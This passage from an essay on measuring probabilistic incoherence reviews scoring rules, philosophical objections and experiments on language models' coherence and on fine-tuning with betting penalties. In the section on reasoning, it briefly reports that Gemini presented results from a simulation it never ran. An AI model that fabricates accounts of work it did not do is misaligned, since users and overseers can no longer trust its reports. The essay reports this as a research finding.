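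The logarithmic measure gives much more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues object to measures that treat credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation as no better or worse than 0.89 and 0.01, merely because both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. If the first error is slightly larger, the measures rank the two models in opposite ways:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in A and not-A | 0.50 and 0.62 | 0.89 and 0.01 |
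| Arbitrage profit | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| Squared distance | 0.0072 | 0.0050 |
| Logarithmic measure | 0.015 | 0.057 |

Model X is worse by the first three measures, but Model Y is almost four times as bad by the last. Which ranking is more useful depends on what people use the answers to decide. Model Y's answers put the probability of not-A at either 11 percent or 1 percent. If not-A is a flood, that difference matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to pay for insurance. It wouldn't change an even-money bet on A, because A is likely either way. Model X's answers could change that bet, because they put the probability of A at either 50 percent or 38 percent.

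The logarithmic measure also has no upper limit. If a model gives a credence of 0 to a logical truth, its score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it.

### Why scores depend on the questions

Adding questions to a list cannot lower arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. The person in the first section who gave rain 0.7 and wind 0.6 is coherent about those two propositions. If a tester also asks about rain and wind together and gets 0.2, the arbitrage profit rises to 0.033, even though the person's opinions may not have changed.

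De Bona and Staffel point out that an incoherent reasoner can always answer a new question without raising their incoherence score, by giving an answer that fits one of the coherent sets nearest to their existing credences. But a reasoner who answers each question separately has no particular reason to give that answer.

Average scores can rise even if the added questions have no logical connection with the old ones, because the arbitrage profit for two unrelated lists combined is the larger of their separate profits. Suppose a model scores 0 on half of all stocks and 0.02 on the other half. Its average is 0.01 for single stocks but 0.015 for random pairs, because three pairs in four include at least one stock on which it scores 0.02.

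Scores from lists with the same number of questions are not necessarily comparable, because one list can give the model more chances to be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar built lists of eight questions about the next day's returns on two stocks, four about the first stock alone and four about both. In some lists, the four joint questions divided up a single range for the first stock, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In others, the joint questions were spread over different ranges, which removed that requirement.

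It also matters whether credences are averaged before or after the arbitrage profit is calculated. Suppose a model gives 0.6 and 0.5 for a claim and its negation in one run, and 0.4 and 0.5 in another. Each run has an arbitrage profit of 0.05, so the average profit is 0.05. But the average credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which have no arbitrage profit.

The score also depends on which worlds the tester counts as possible. Savage's bettor has a credence of 0.1 in each value of a digit of π. The arbitrage profit against these credences is 0 if the tester counts every value as possible, but 0.90 if the tester counts only the true value as possible.

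*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) suggests using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, in response to Savage's challenge. This would let a reasoner make progress by thinking. For example, someone who correctly rules out five of the ten digits and gives the others 0.2 each reduces the arbitrage profit from 0.90 to 0.80. But only someone who already knows the digit can calculate these profits.

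### The case for becoming less incoherent

A measure of incoherence is more useful if a lower score is better in some way. Staffel's strategy is to identify a benefit of full coherence and then show that reasoners gain more of it as they approach coherence. De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make credences more accurate. Staffel's book adds that at least one of these ways also reduces the sure loss from Dutch books.

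Suppose Joshua is about to toss a coin and has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. By squared distance, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. As he moves straight toward them, his scores change as follows:

| Credences in heads and tails | Summed Brier score, however the coin lands | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.545 | 0.15 |
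| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

Joshua benefits in both ways at every step, even if he never becomes fully coherent. This answers the complaint that an unreachable ideal is irrelevant to limited reasoners.

But the result applies only to particular routes, and does not establish that the less incoherent of two reasoners is more accurate. Joshua would also be coherent if he moved to 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, but his Brier score would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads.

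### Incoherence and good decisions

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek (2022) uses Joshua's case to argue that the sure loss from a Dutch book is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In the full example, Joshua knows that the coin has a 20 percent chance of landing heads, and his credence in heads is right. His only mistake is his credence in tails.

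He could move his credences halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, or halfway to the correct 0.2 and 0.8. Both moves reduce the arbitrage profit available against him from 0.30 to 0.15. But given the chances he knows, his expected Brier score is 0.545 after the first move and 0.41 after the second.

The first route can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua can choose between a safe option, which pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If the chance of heads is 20 percent, the risky option is worth 4.6 on average and the safe one 3.8. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses the risky option, but he switches to the safe one if that credence rises above 1/3. If he relies on his credence in tails, he already chooses the safe option, and he would still choose it after raising that credence to 0.5,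 because he takes the risky one only above 2/3. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 can therefore make this decision worse but not better.

Konek adds that Joshua would do better to act on credences of 0.2 and 0.794 than on 0.5 and 0.5, even though only the first pair is open to a Dutch book.

De Bona and Staffel have a partial reply. They recommend small corrections for reasoners who don't know where their incoherence came from. Someone who discovers the source of the error should fix that error, even if another correction would be smaller. Joshua knows the source of his, so their theory doesn't require him to move to 0.5 and 0.5. But a small sure loss still isn't evidence of good advice.

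Konek proposes keeping Staffel's strategy but measuring practical value by how far the actions that a credence recommends fall short of the best available action, averaged over many possible decisions. Konek proves that this average is a proper scoring rule. For credences in a claim and its negation, some move toward coherence then improves both accuracy and decisions, provided the rules for scoring accuracy and decisions are similar enough. The Brier and logarithmic scores are similar enough, but some other pairs are not.

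### Updating and luck

Another objection is about what happens when incoherent reasoners learn something. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic imagines two reasoners with credences about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. The first spreads credence over the possible values of θ in proportion to 1/(1 − θ), and the second in proportion to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Babic doesn't rescale either set of credences to total 1, so both reasoners are incoherent.

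The reasoners toss the coin once and multiply their credence in each value of θ by the probability that it gave to the result. The totals are then:

| | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoner | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Second reasoner | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The first reasoner starts out more incoherent than the second and stays that way if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the first reasoner becomes perfectly coherent, so the second is now more incoherent. Babic argues that a judgment about who is more rational should not depend on luck, since both reasoners used the same rule to respond to the evidence.

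The total doesn't have to be infinite. Suppose someone has a credence of 1 that a coin lands tails 90 percent of the time and 0.25 that it does so 10 percent of the time. These hypotheses can't both be true, so the total of 1.25 is too high by 0.25. After tails the total is 0.925, which is closer to 1, but after heads it is 0.325, which is further away.

These examples depend on leaving out the last step of Bayes' rule, which divides by the total so that the new credences add up to 1. Without that step, even a coherent reasoner who spread credence evenly over every bias would have a total of 0.5 after one toss. Babic omits the step because it would erase the incoherence the theory is supposed to measure. That is a fair reason to study the case, but the result is less worrying for anyone willing to rescale. Babic also accepts the Dutch book argument and objects only to the accuracy argument.

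De Bona and Staffel propose a different way to update. In their example, Jane and Clara have the same incoherent credences: 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. If they learn B, Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A, and Clara plans to have 0.3. With each stake limited to 1, a bettor can already take 0.10 from either of them. Jane's plan adds nothing to this loss because it fits one of the nearest coherent sets, in which the first two credences are both 0.45. Clara's plan adds about 0.13. De Bona and Staffel recommend plans that add nothing to the loss, which also make the reasoner coherent after learning B, but they don't claim that rationality requires such plans.

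### When accuracy costs coherence

Thorstad's objection in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* is about methods of thinking. Besides the example of comparing cities, Thorstad describes someone who buys cereal every week for their Aunt Edna and must judge which of two brands she would prefer. One method is to think hard the first time, reuse the answer for some months, and then think hard again. Meanwhile, the muesli that Edna liked slowly gets smaller and more expensive. One week the shopper judges that Edna would prefer the muesli, and the next week the granola, although neither the cereals nor Edna has changed since the week before.

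Another method is to apply the same quick rule every week, such as "choose the better quality". This avoids the sudden reversal, but the shopper keeps buying muesli long after Edna would have switched. The first method produces inconsistent judgments because the shopper thinks better at some times than at others.

The same thing can happen with credences. Suppose a reasoner takes a quick look and assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to not-A, which is coherent. It then has time to think harder only about A, and raises that credence to 0.9. If A is true, the summed Brier score improves from 0.32 to 0.17, but the arbitrage profit rises from 0 to 0.15. Here the reasoner could easily restore coherence and keep the accuracy gain by lowering its credence in not-A to 0.1. With hundreds of connected questions, updating the other answers after every improvement could take more effort than it is worth.

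Thorstad concludes that limited reasoners should sometimes accept a less coherent method to get better judgments, but doesn't say how much coherence they should give up. A lower incoherence score is therefore weak evidence that a reasoner uses a better method, unless the tester also compares accuracy and effort.

The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found little evidence that incoherence harms people in practice (*How bad is incoherence?*, 2016). One likely reason is that most people never meet a bettor who knows their credences, and could refuse the bets if they did. Incoherent credences can still lead to bad decisions without a bettor, but the size of the sure loss is a poor guide to how harmful those decisions will be.

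## What measurements of language models show

Researchers have scored dozens of language models for incoherence, but the scores don't show what causes it. Limited computation is only one possible cause. If it were the main one, models should become more coherent when they compute more, and the worst violations should involve logical relations that take work to see. If a model's answers become incoherent because the user mentioned an irrelevant detail, such as a cup of coffee, limited computation is probably not the cause.

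### Stock forecasts from 15 models

The stock example in earlier sections comes from an experiment by Andrews and Sarkar with 15 models and 365,100 answers. They picked 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025, and gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns without its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range, each pair of ranges and each set of three, 14 questions in all. They asked each question in a fresh session, then used a linear program to find the arbitrage profit for each set of 14 answers.

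The mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent on an average stock-day would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, changes of 0.2 points would be enough. Rounding can account for a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's 0.002.

Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The mean Brier score per question was between 0.197 and 0.216 for every model. More coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. The geometry of the Brier score helps explain this. If every coherent set of answers differs from the model's by at least 0.2 on some question, moving to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to improve the summed score by at least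 0.2² = 0.04, which is only about 0.003 per question over 14 questions.

This incoherence doesn't look like a result of limited computation, because the task requires hardly any. A model that settled on four probabilities, one for each range, and added them up as needed would be coherent on all 14 questions. More powerful models also weren't necessarily more coherent. Of the 15 models tested, neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025.

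Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B in various ways:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on mean arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
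| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask all 14 questions together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The most informative change is asking all 14 questions together. The model then had access to all the questions at once, but its reply was still limited to 8,192 tokens, the same limit it had for a single answer. Its answers were almost perfectly coherent, which is hard to explain if a shortage of computation causes incoherence.

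The results with irrelevant remarks support the same conclusion. One user mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and another mentioned a phone battery at 70 percent. The largest increases came when a user felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. These remarks don't make the 14 questions harder to answer consistently, but a number in a remark could pull the answers toward it and make them incoherent. Suppose the coherent answers for an event and its complement are 0.30 and 0.70, and a mention of 70 percent moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The first becomes 0.34 and the second stays the same, so they add up to 1.04. The arbitrage profit is then 0.02, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

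Chance doesn't explain much either. The model gave the same answer in all five runs to 95 percent of the questions, and averaging the runs helped only modestly. This also counts against Goldstein's explanation from the debate about rationality, in which a model is divided between several hypotheses. In Goldstein's example, the most likely answer about A has a weight of 0.4, so five samples would all agree less than 2 percent of the time.

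Two results fit the limited-computation explanation better. Giving the model the frequencies saved it some counting and made it more coherent, but it became less coherent when told to do the counting itself. The instructions also told it to adjust the counts by judgment, which it may have done differently in different sessions. The second result is that closer logical links between the questions raised incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions that each involved two stocks, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. Among lists of equal length, the more closely linked ones scored 0.0010 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days.

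Joint probabilities are harder to work out, so limited computation may have contributed. But the linked lists also contain one more equation, which errors of any origin would violate. Incoherence can also rise when the logic stays the same. For questions about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, with the same four ranges, the mean profit was 0.007 to 0.008, three to four times the figure for the next day.

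All of these variations used GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent. Mistral's much larger incoherence might not disappear so easily if the model were given all 14 questions together.

### Separate and shared sessions

A second experiment, in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), compared separate and shared sessions for three other models. It used 30 small scenarios built from a forecasting benchmark's questions about future events. Ten scenarios paired a claim with its negation. Another ten each had a series of six thresholds, such as whether a share price would fall below $150, $140 and so on. The last ten each had two wordings of the same question.

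When each question was asked in a separate session, almost every model failed more than half of the scenarios of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave a 35 percent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88 percent probability that it would not. It gave a 60 percent probability that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbas at the end of October, but an 80 percent probability that it would control at least 75 percent. When the questions were asked one after another in a single session, Gemini failed only 10 percent of the scenarios, and Gemma 4 failed one out of 30. The third model, Qwen 2.5, also improved a good deal.

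The failure rates for separate sessions probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure, so a total one point away from 100 percent would count as much as Gemini's 23-point miss on Taiwan. The models also answered with some randomness, which produces small differences between sessions. Not all of the paired wordings mean the same thing. One pair asked whether courts would "block" a set of ballot restrictions and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A temporary order can block restrictions without striking them down, so Qwen's answers of 70 and 60 percent might be coherent.

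The models' answers are much more coherent within a shared session than across separate ones. Filbry and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no access to their earlier answers when the sessions are separate. In a shared session, a model could be coherent just by keeping its later answers consistent with its first ones, so the coherent answers aren't necessarily better forecasts than the incoherent ones.

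### When more reasoning helps

Gemini and Gemma were incoherent across sessions even though they could reason before answering these questions. Filbry and colleagues didn't repeat the questions with reasoning switched off, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing models on the law of total probability. For example, suppose a strike has a probability of 0.3, and a train is late with probability 0.9 if there is a strike and 0.2 if there isn't. The overall probability that the train is late must be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

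The two most coherent models in that study reasoned the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing different questions within one model is also misleading, since a hard question could both lengthen the reasoning and make the answers less coherent. The study therefore compared three wordings of each of 83 questions. In every model, the wordings that led to longer reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent. However, the study did not control how long the models reasoned, so making a model reason for longer than it normally would could still affect its coherence.

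Reasoning makes a large difference on another kind of task. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins and told the model how likely each class was to begin with and how measurements were distributed within it. They then gave the model a measurement and asked for the new probability of each class. In an example with four classes, one measurement should raise the probability of the first class from 0.25 to 0.967. Gemma 4 answered 0.643 with reasoning switched off, but wrote out the calculation and reached the correct answer with reasoning switched on.

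A harder version of the task has no exact formula, so the sensible method is to run a simulation. Gemini's output identified this method, but Gemini could not run code and reported results from a simulation that never took place. It gave one class a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was about 0.26. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266.

This is the clearest effect of limited computation in any of these studies. The numbers in the prompt entail the answer, so a model that accepts them and answers 0.643 is incoherent, even though its probabilities for the four classes add up to 1. It has all the information it needs in one session, and extra computation fixes the error. When a model answers about Taiwan in two sessions, the calculation is trivial, but half of the input is missing, and more computation in one session won't reveal the answer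 it gave in the other.

Reasoning also helped when the probabilities came from the model itself. In a game of Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues used each model's own judgments about animals, such as how likely an animal is to swim, to calculate what its later beliefs should be. Without reasoning, the models' answers soon diverged from those their judgments implied. With reasoning, Gemma 4 remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

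### One claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy's theorem predicts that a model trained on authors who disagree will give different answers to questions written in different styles. Dragonevskiy also tested four small models on 600 groups of related claims, some about real capitals, rivers and mountains and some about invented people and objects. The credences came from the probabilities of the first token of the answer, so the models could not reason in writing first. The question formats included a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

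| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between the two formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.151 between formats means that the model's credences in the same claim differ by 30 percentage points.

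Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to give up on the project if the median profits within a format were all below 0.05, and they were. The medians were low partly because only questions about negations expose a model that says yes to everything with near certainty. Such a model's credences of 1 in A, 1 in B and 1 in "A and B" are coherent, as are its identical answers to two wordings of one question. Asking it about a claim and its negation yields a profit of up to 0.5. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in the Russian format, the median profit on negations was 0.472, so the model typically gave nearly the same extreme answer to a claim and to its negation.

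The larger Qwen models had credences close to 0 or 1 on almost everything, including claims about invented objects, where 0.5 would be more sensible. Dragonevskiy concludes that the apparent increase in coherence with size is at least partly an increase in confidence. SmolLM3 had this problem to a lesser degree, and was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

The differences between formats don't seem to result from limited computation, since the model only has to recognize the same claim in two languages, not derive anything. The 7B model also did three times worse between formats than the 3B model, even though a larger model does more computation for each token. This is only weak evidence, because the models may differ in other ways. The 7B model's inconsistencies over negations and rewordings were concentrated in a few subjects. The median profit was 0.43 for the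 heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, but zero for capitals and for people's ages. When the model doesn't know a fact, the phrasing of the question seems to decide the answer.

These results fit Dragonevskiy's theorem about authors and styles, but Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern after seeing the data and does not call it a test of the theorem. The measurements were also fragile. In the first run, one of the answer letters was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some of the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run. A third format gave answers that hardly correlated with those in the other two, so a study using only that format would have measured something quite different from the same models.

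### Models built to return probabilities

Some commercial models return only probabilities. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, reads a text and gives the probability of "yes" to a question about it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, a medical abstract might support the answer yes to a research question, support the answer no, or leave it uncertain. They asked Jev whether each label applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not.

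The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, which is an arbitrage profit of 0.032. Jev's answers vary slightly when someone repeats an identical request, but that noise alone would produce a difference of only 0.013. About four fifths of the incoherence is therefore systematic, and Li and colleagues found that much of it comes from probabilities that are too high. Since one of three labels always applies, their probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

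A steady lean toward "yes" isn't what one would expect from a system that runs out of time on hard problems. Jev's misses were much larger when it was unsure (0.142) than when it was confident (0.018), which might suggest that harder cases caused them, but Li and colleagues found no detectable relation between Jev's incoherence and disagreement among human readers on the 100 items for which they knew that disagreement. Sensitivity to wording may account for part of the result. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, although the two phrases describe the same event here.

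Li and colleagues also put all ten questions about an item into one request. A similar change had removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, but Jev's average miss stayed at 0.064. One likely reason is that decision models often treat the questions in a request separately. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 openly released decision models and found that for 19 of them, the other questions in a request made little difference to an answer. Feng counts this as a virtue, since a user may not want one question to influence another, but it means the model can't use its first answer to get the second one right. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design, so outsiders can't check whether it treats questions separately.

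Negation was the weakest point for all 21 models. When Feng negated a question by asking "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", the two probabilities came within 0.05 of adding up to 1 in only 7 percent of pairs. The models gave identical answers when Feng repeated a request, so random variation did not cause these failures. Feng also scored an artificial reference that assigns equal probability to every possible answer, regardless of the text. It got 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, while the best real model got 83.9. Uninformative answers can evidently earn a high coherence score, just as Dragonevskiy's low medians came partly from excessive confidence.

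The audit of Jev also contains the best demonstration of how much the readout matters. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B and obtained its credences in two ways:

| Qwen3.8-27B | First-token probabilities | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum for a statement and its negation | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average distance from a sum of 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, out of 480 | 196 | 10 |
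| Pairs with "yes" to both, out of 480 | 4 | 47 |

These results support Matta and colleagues' warning that incoherence can come from the readout. The weights were the same in both columns, but one readout erred toward "no" and the other toward "yes", so at least one of them must be distorting whatever credences the model has. The measured incoherence was more than twice as high with first-token probabilities as with the numbers the model gave when asked.

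### Unproved mathematical claims

Nearly all of these questions are about the everyday world, such as share prices, elections and rivers. Andrews notes that logical induction instead deals with logical statements. In the experiments, the models are uncertain about the facts, while the logical relations between the questions are simple and the tester knows them in advance. The philosophical excuse for limited reasoners covers uncertainty about logical relations that take a lot of work to discover. Apart from the protein calculations, these experiments hardly test that kind of uncertainty.

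The closest evidence about unproved claims comes from a study of research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, giving itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling each one. The model gave a probability of success for each conjecture, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's average probability of success for these was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes. It settled nine, or 10.3 percent, all with computer-checked proofs.

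The probabilities carried some information about which problems the model would solve. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 0.75, compared with five of the other 70. But their mean Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving every problem 0.5.

Limited computation may explain why the model failed to solve 78 problems, but it doesn't explain why the model expected to solve most of them. A limited reasoner can still estimate how often it will succeed. Someone who has tried many open problems and solved one in ten can expect about the same rate next time without being any better at mathematics. Part of the overconfidence may come from how the list was made. The model kept only problems to which it gave at least a 0.5 probability of success, which tends to favor problems it has overrated. Khaitan and colleagues also didn't fix how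 much effort the model would put into each problem, so it isn't entirely clear what a probability of success referred to.

This is a failure of calibration, not of coherence. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to settle each conjecture, by a proof or a counterexample, not how likely the conjecture was to be true. A credence of 0.6 in settling a conjecture is compatible with any credence in its truth. They also didn't ask about negations or about conjectures that follow from one another, or compare the model's credences after different amounts of thinking, all of which a test of the theory would need.

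Two of the nine solved problems happen to come close to such a test. The model's proof of one conjecture also leads to a proof of the other. Before attempting them, the model estimated a 0.80 chance of settling the first and a 0.70 chance of settling the second. If it had already found the connection, and the 0.80 had been for a proof alone, its estimate for the second should have been at least 0.80. But the 0.80 also included the chance of finding a counterexample, which wouldn't have settled the second conjecture. The model also may not have found the connection until it found the proof, and in that case the lower estimate would be the kind of incoherence that Hacking and Garber wanted to excuse.

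## What training experiments show about avoidable incoherence

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. It changes the model's weights but need not change how much computation the model does per answer, so it can test whether limited computation explains a model's incoherence. If a fine-tuned model gives coherent answers that are as accurate as before, with the same computation per answer, then a shortage of computation can't explain why the original model was incoherent.

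Researchers also have to check accuracy, because a model that assigns probability 0.5 to every claim and to its negation never contradicts itself. Training also uses computation beyond what the model uses to answer. Someone who has memorized the multiplication tables can answer in a second what once took a minute, but they couldn't have answered that quickly before memorizing them. Successful fine-tuning therefore shows that a developer could have avoided an inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the untrained model could have avoided it while answering.

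### Penalizing a model for guaranteed losses

Andrews proposes using Dutch books in training. The developer calculates the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers, then adjusts the model to reduce that profit. This requires knowing how the claims are logically related but not which are true, so a computer can easily generate the questions.

Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A control version practiced only on yes-or-no questions about real-world facts. The other version practiced on the same questions but also paid a penalty equal to the arbitrage profit on pairs of answers. For credences p(A) and p(not-A), the penalty was

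$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,p(A) + p(\text{not-}A) - 1\,\big|,$$

so credences of 0.8 and 0.6 would cost 0.2. If the model gave different credences to one claim in two question formats, the penalty was half the difference. The credences came from the first token of each answer, which kept the computation per answer the same in both versions.

Dragonevskiy trained four copies of each version and tested them on claims that had not appeared in training. The last row of the table covers questions where the model reads a chain of comparisons, such as "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C", and then answers a question about A and C.

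| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Mean profit on one claim in two formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.862 | 0.789 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 0.720 | 0.950 | 0.704 |

The penalty almost eliminated incoherence over negation, but accuracy varied widely between the copies, which the average does not show. One copy was nearly coherent and still got 85.5 percent of the facts and 97.5 percent of the chains right. Two others did no better than chance on the chains. Copies failed either by giving everything a credence of about 0.5 or by giving extreme credences that fitted together but had little to do with the truth. Both patterns avoid the penalty because the credences in a claim and its negation still add up to 1, whether they are 0.5 and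 0.5 or 1 and 0 the wrong way round. Andrews recommended such penalties only alongside other training goals because of this danger.

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy gave the betting penalty less weight and added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. Across ten copies of each version, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, against 0.282 for the control. Accuracy was 0.848 on new facts, against 0.832 for the control, and 0.914 on chains, against 0.940. The copies varied too much to tell whether either difference in accuracy was real, but there was no clear loss of accuracy. Eight of the ten copies met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

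On these questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a single token of output could be far more coherent with about the same accuracy, so limited computation is a poor explanation for the incoherence that the penalty removed.

### Which penalty made the difference

The second experiment added two penalties at once, so Dragonevskiy also trained a version with only the penalty for squared error:

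| | Facts only | With error penalty | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on a claim and its negation | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit on one claim in two formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The error penalty accounts for some of the improvement on negations. If it pushes the credence in a true claim toward 1 and the credence in its negation toward 0, the two come closer to adding up to 1. But the penalty did not improve agreement between formats.

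That second result somewhat supports Dragonevskiy's view, based on the theorem about authors who disagree, that only training on comparisons can close the gap between formats. Rewarding accuracy should also close the gap where the model learns the truth, but the test used new claims, and the model probably hadn't learned whether many of them were true. Learning in both Russian and English that one river is longer than another doesn't teach a model to give the same answer in both languages about a river it hasn't learned about.

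Training on facts alone made some incoherence worse. It raised accuracy from 0.553 to 0.832, but the mean profit on sets of three comparisons also rose, from 0.004 to 0.020. With both penalties, the mean profit fell to 0.0015, although the betting penalty covered only pairs. Dragonevskiy had predicted that training on pairs would carry over to new pairs but not to sets of three. The prediction failed for comparisons in all ten copies. In the first experiment, however, conjunctions were no more coherent after training than before. Since the untrained model was already nearly coherent about comparisons, the main benefit of the penalty here was to keep training on facts from making the model less coherent.

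A model might also avoid the penalty by learning to handle only the negation phrase used in training. Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, and then tested it on a Russian negation phrase that was not used in training. The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control. With the training phrase, the median was practically zero, so most but not quite all of what the model had learned applied to negation in general.

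The Phi results also show that a low median can hide incoherence. The median profit on negations rounded to zero, but the mean was 0.076, down from 0.221. If half of the pairs had almost no incoherence, the other half must have averaged about 0.15. Qwen's very low medians could hide a similar group of badly incoherent answers.

### Mixed results at 7 billion parameters

The same settings worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target. But one of the four copies fell to 51.3 percent accuracy on yes-or-no facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. The other two were coherent and accurate.

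Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker betting penalty in two copies and a stronger error penalty in two more. None of the four collapsed, and their factual accuracy was between 76 and 80 percent. Four runs are too few to establish a reliable method, but they suggest that the settings caused the earlier collapse. The results give no evidence that larger models have to give up accuracy to become coherent.

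### Correcting answers afterwards

An operator can also replace the model's answers with the nearest coherent ones, without changing the model. Credences of 0.8 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation become 0.6 and 0.4. If the model gives a claim different credences under two wordings, both become their average. The arithmetic is trivial, and the accuracy theorem guarantees a better summed Brier score whether the claim is true or false.

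Dragonevskiy applied this correction to the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers about 412 propositions. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on pairs of claims and negations but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on pairs of paraphrases.

The fall looks like a counterexample to the theorem, but the two results measure different things. Accuracy here is the share of credences on the correct side of 0.5, and the theorem is about squared error. Suppose a claim is true and the model gives it 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in the other:

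| | Credences | Correct answers | Summed Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.55 and 0.35 | 1 of 2 | 0.625 |
| After correction | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0 of 2 | 0.605 |

The Brier score improves by 0.02 even though the model now gets both answers wrong. If the claim had been false, the score would have improved by the same amount, and the model would now get both answers right.

When two wordings lead to opposite answers, exactly one of them is right. The correction makes both answers match the credence that was further from 0.5. The same happens when a model says yes to both a claim and its negation. Accuracy therefore rises only if the more confident answer is usually the right one. That was apparently true for the negations but not for the paraphrases. (The drop on paraphrases involved 14 answers at most, so it could also be chance.)

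Dragonevskiy considers training better than correction because the trained model was accurate about 85 percent of the time, but the corrected model had never practiced on the facts. It would be fairer to apply the correction to the control version, which had practiced on them. The stronger argument for training is that it is more practical, because a trained model can give a coherent answer to a single question, whereas to correct an answer, the operator must also ask the related question and know how the two are related.

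### Training models on their own answers

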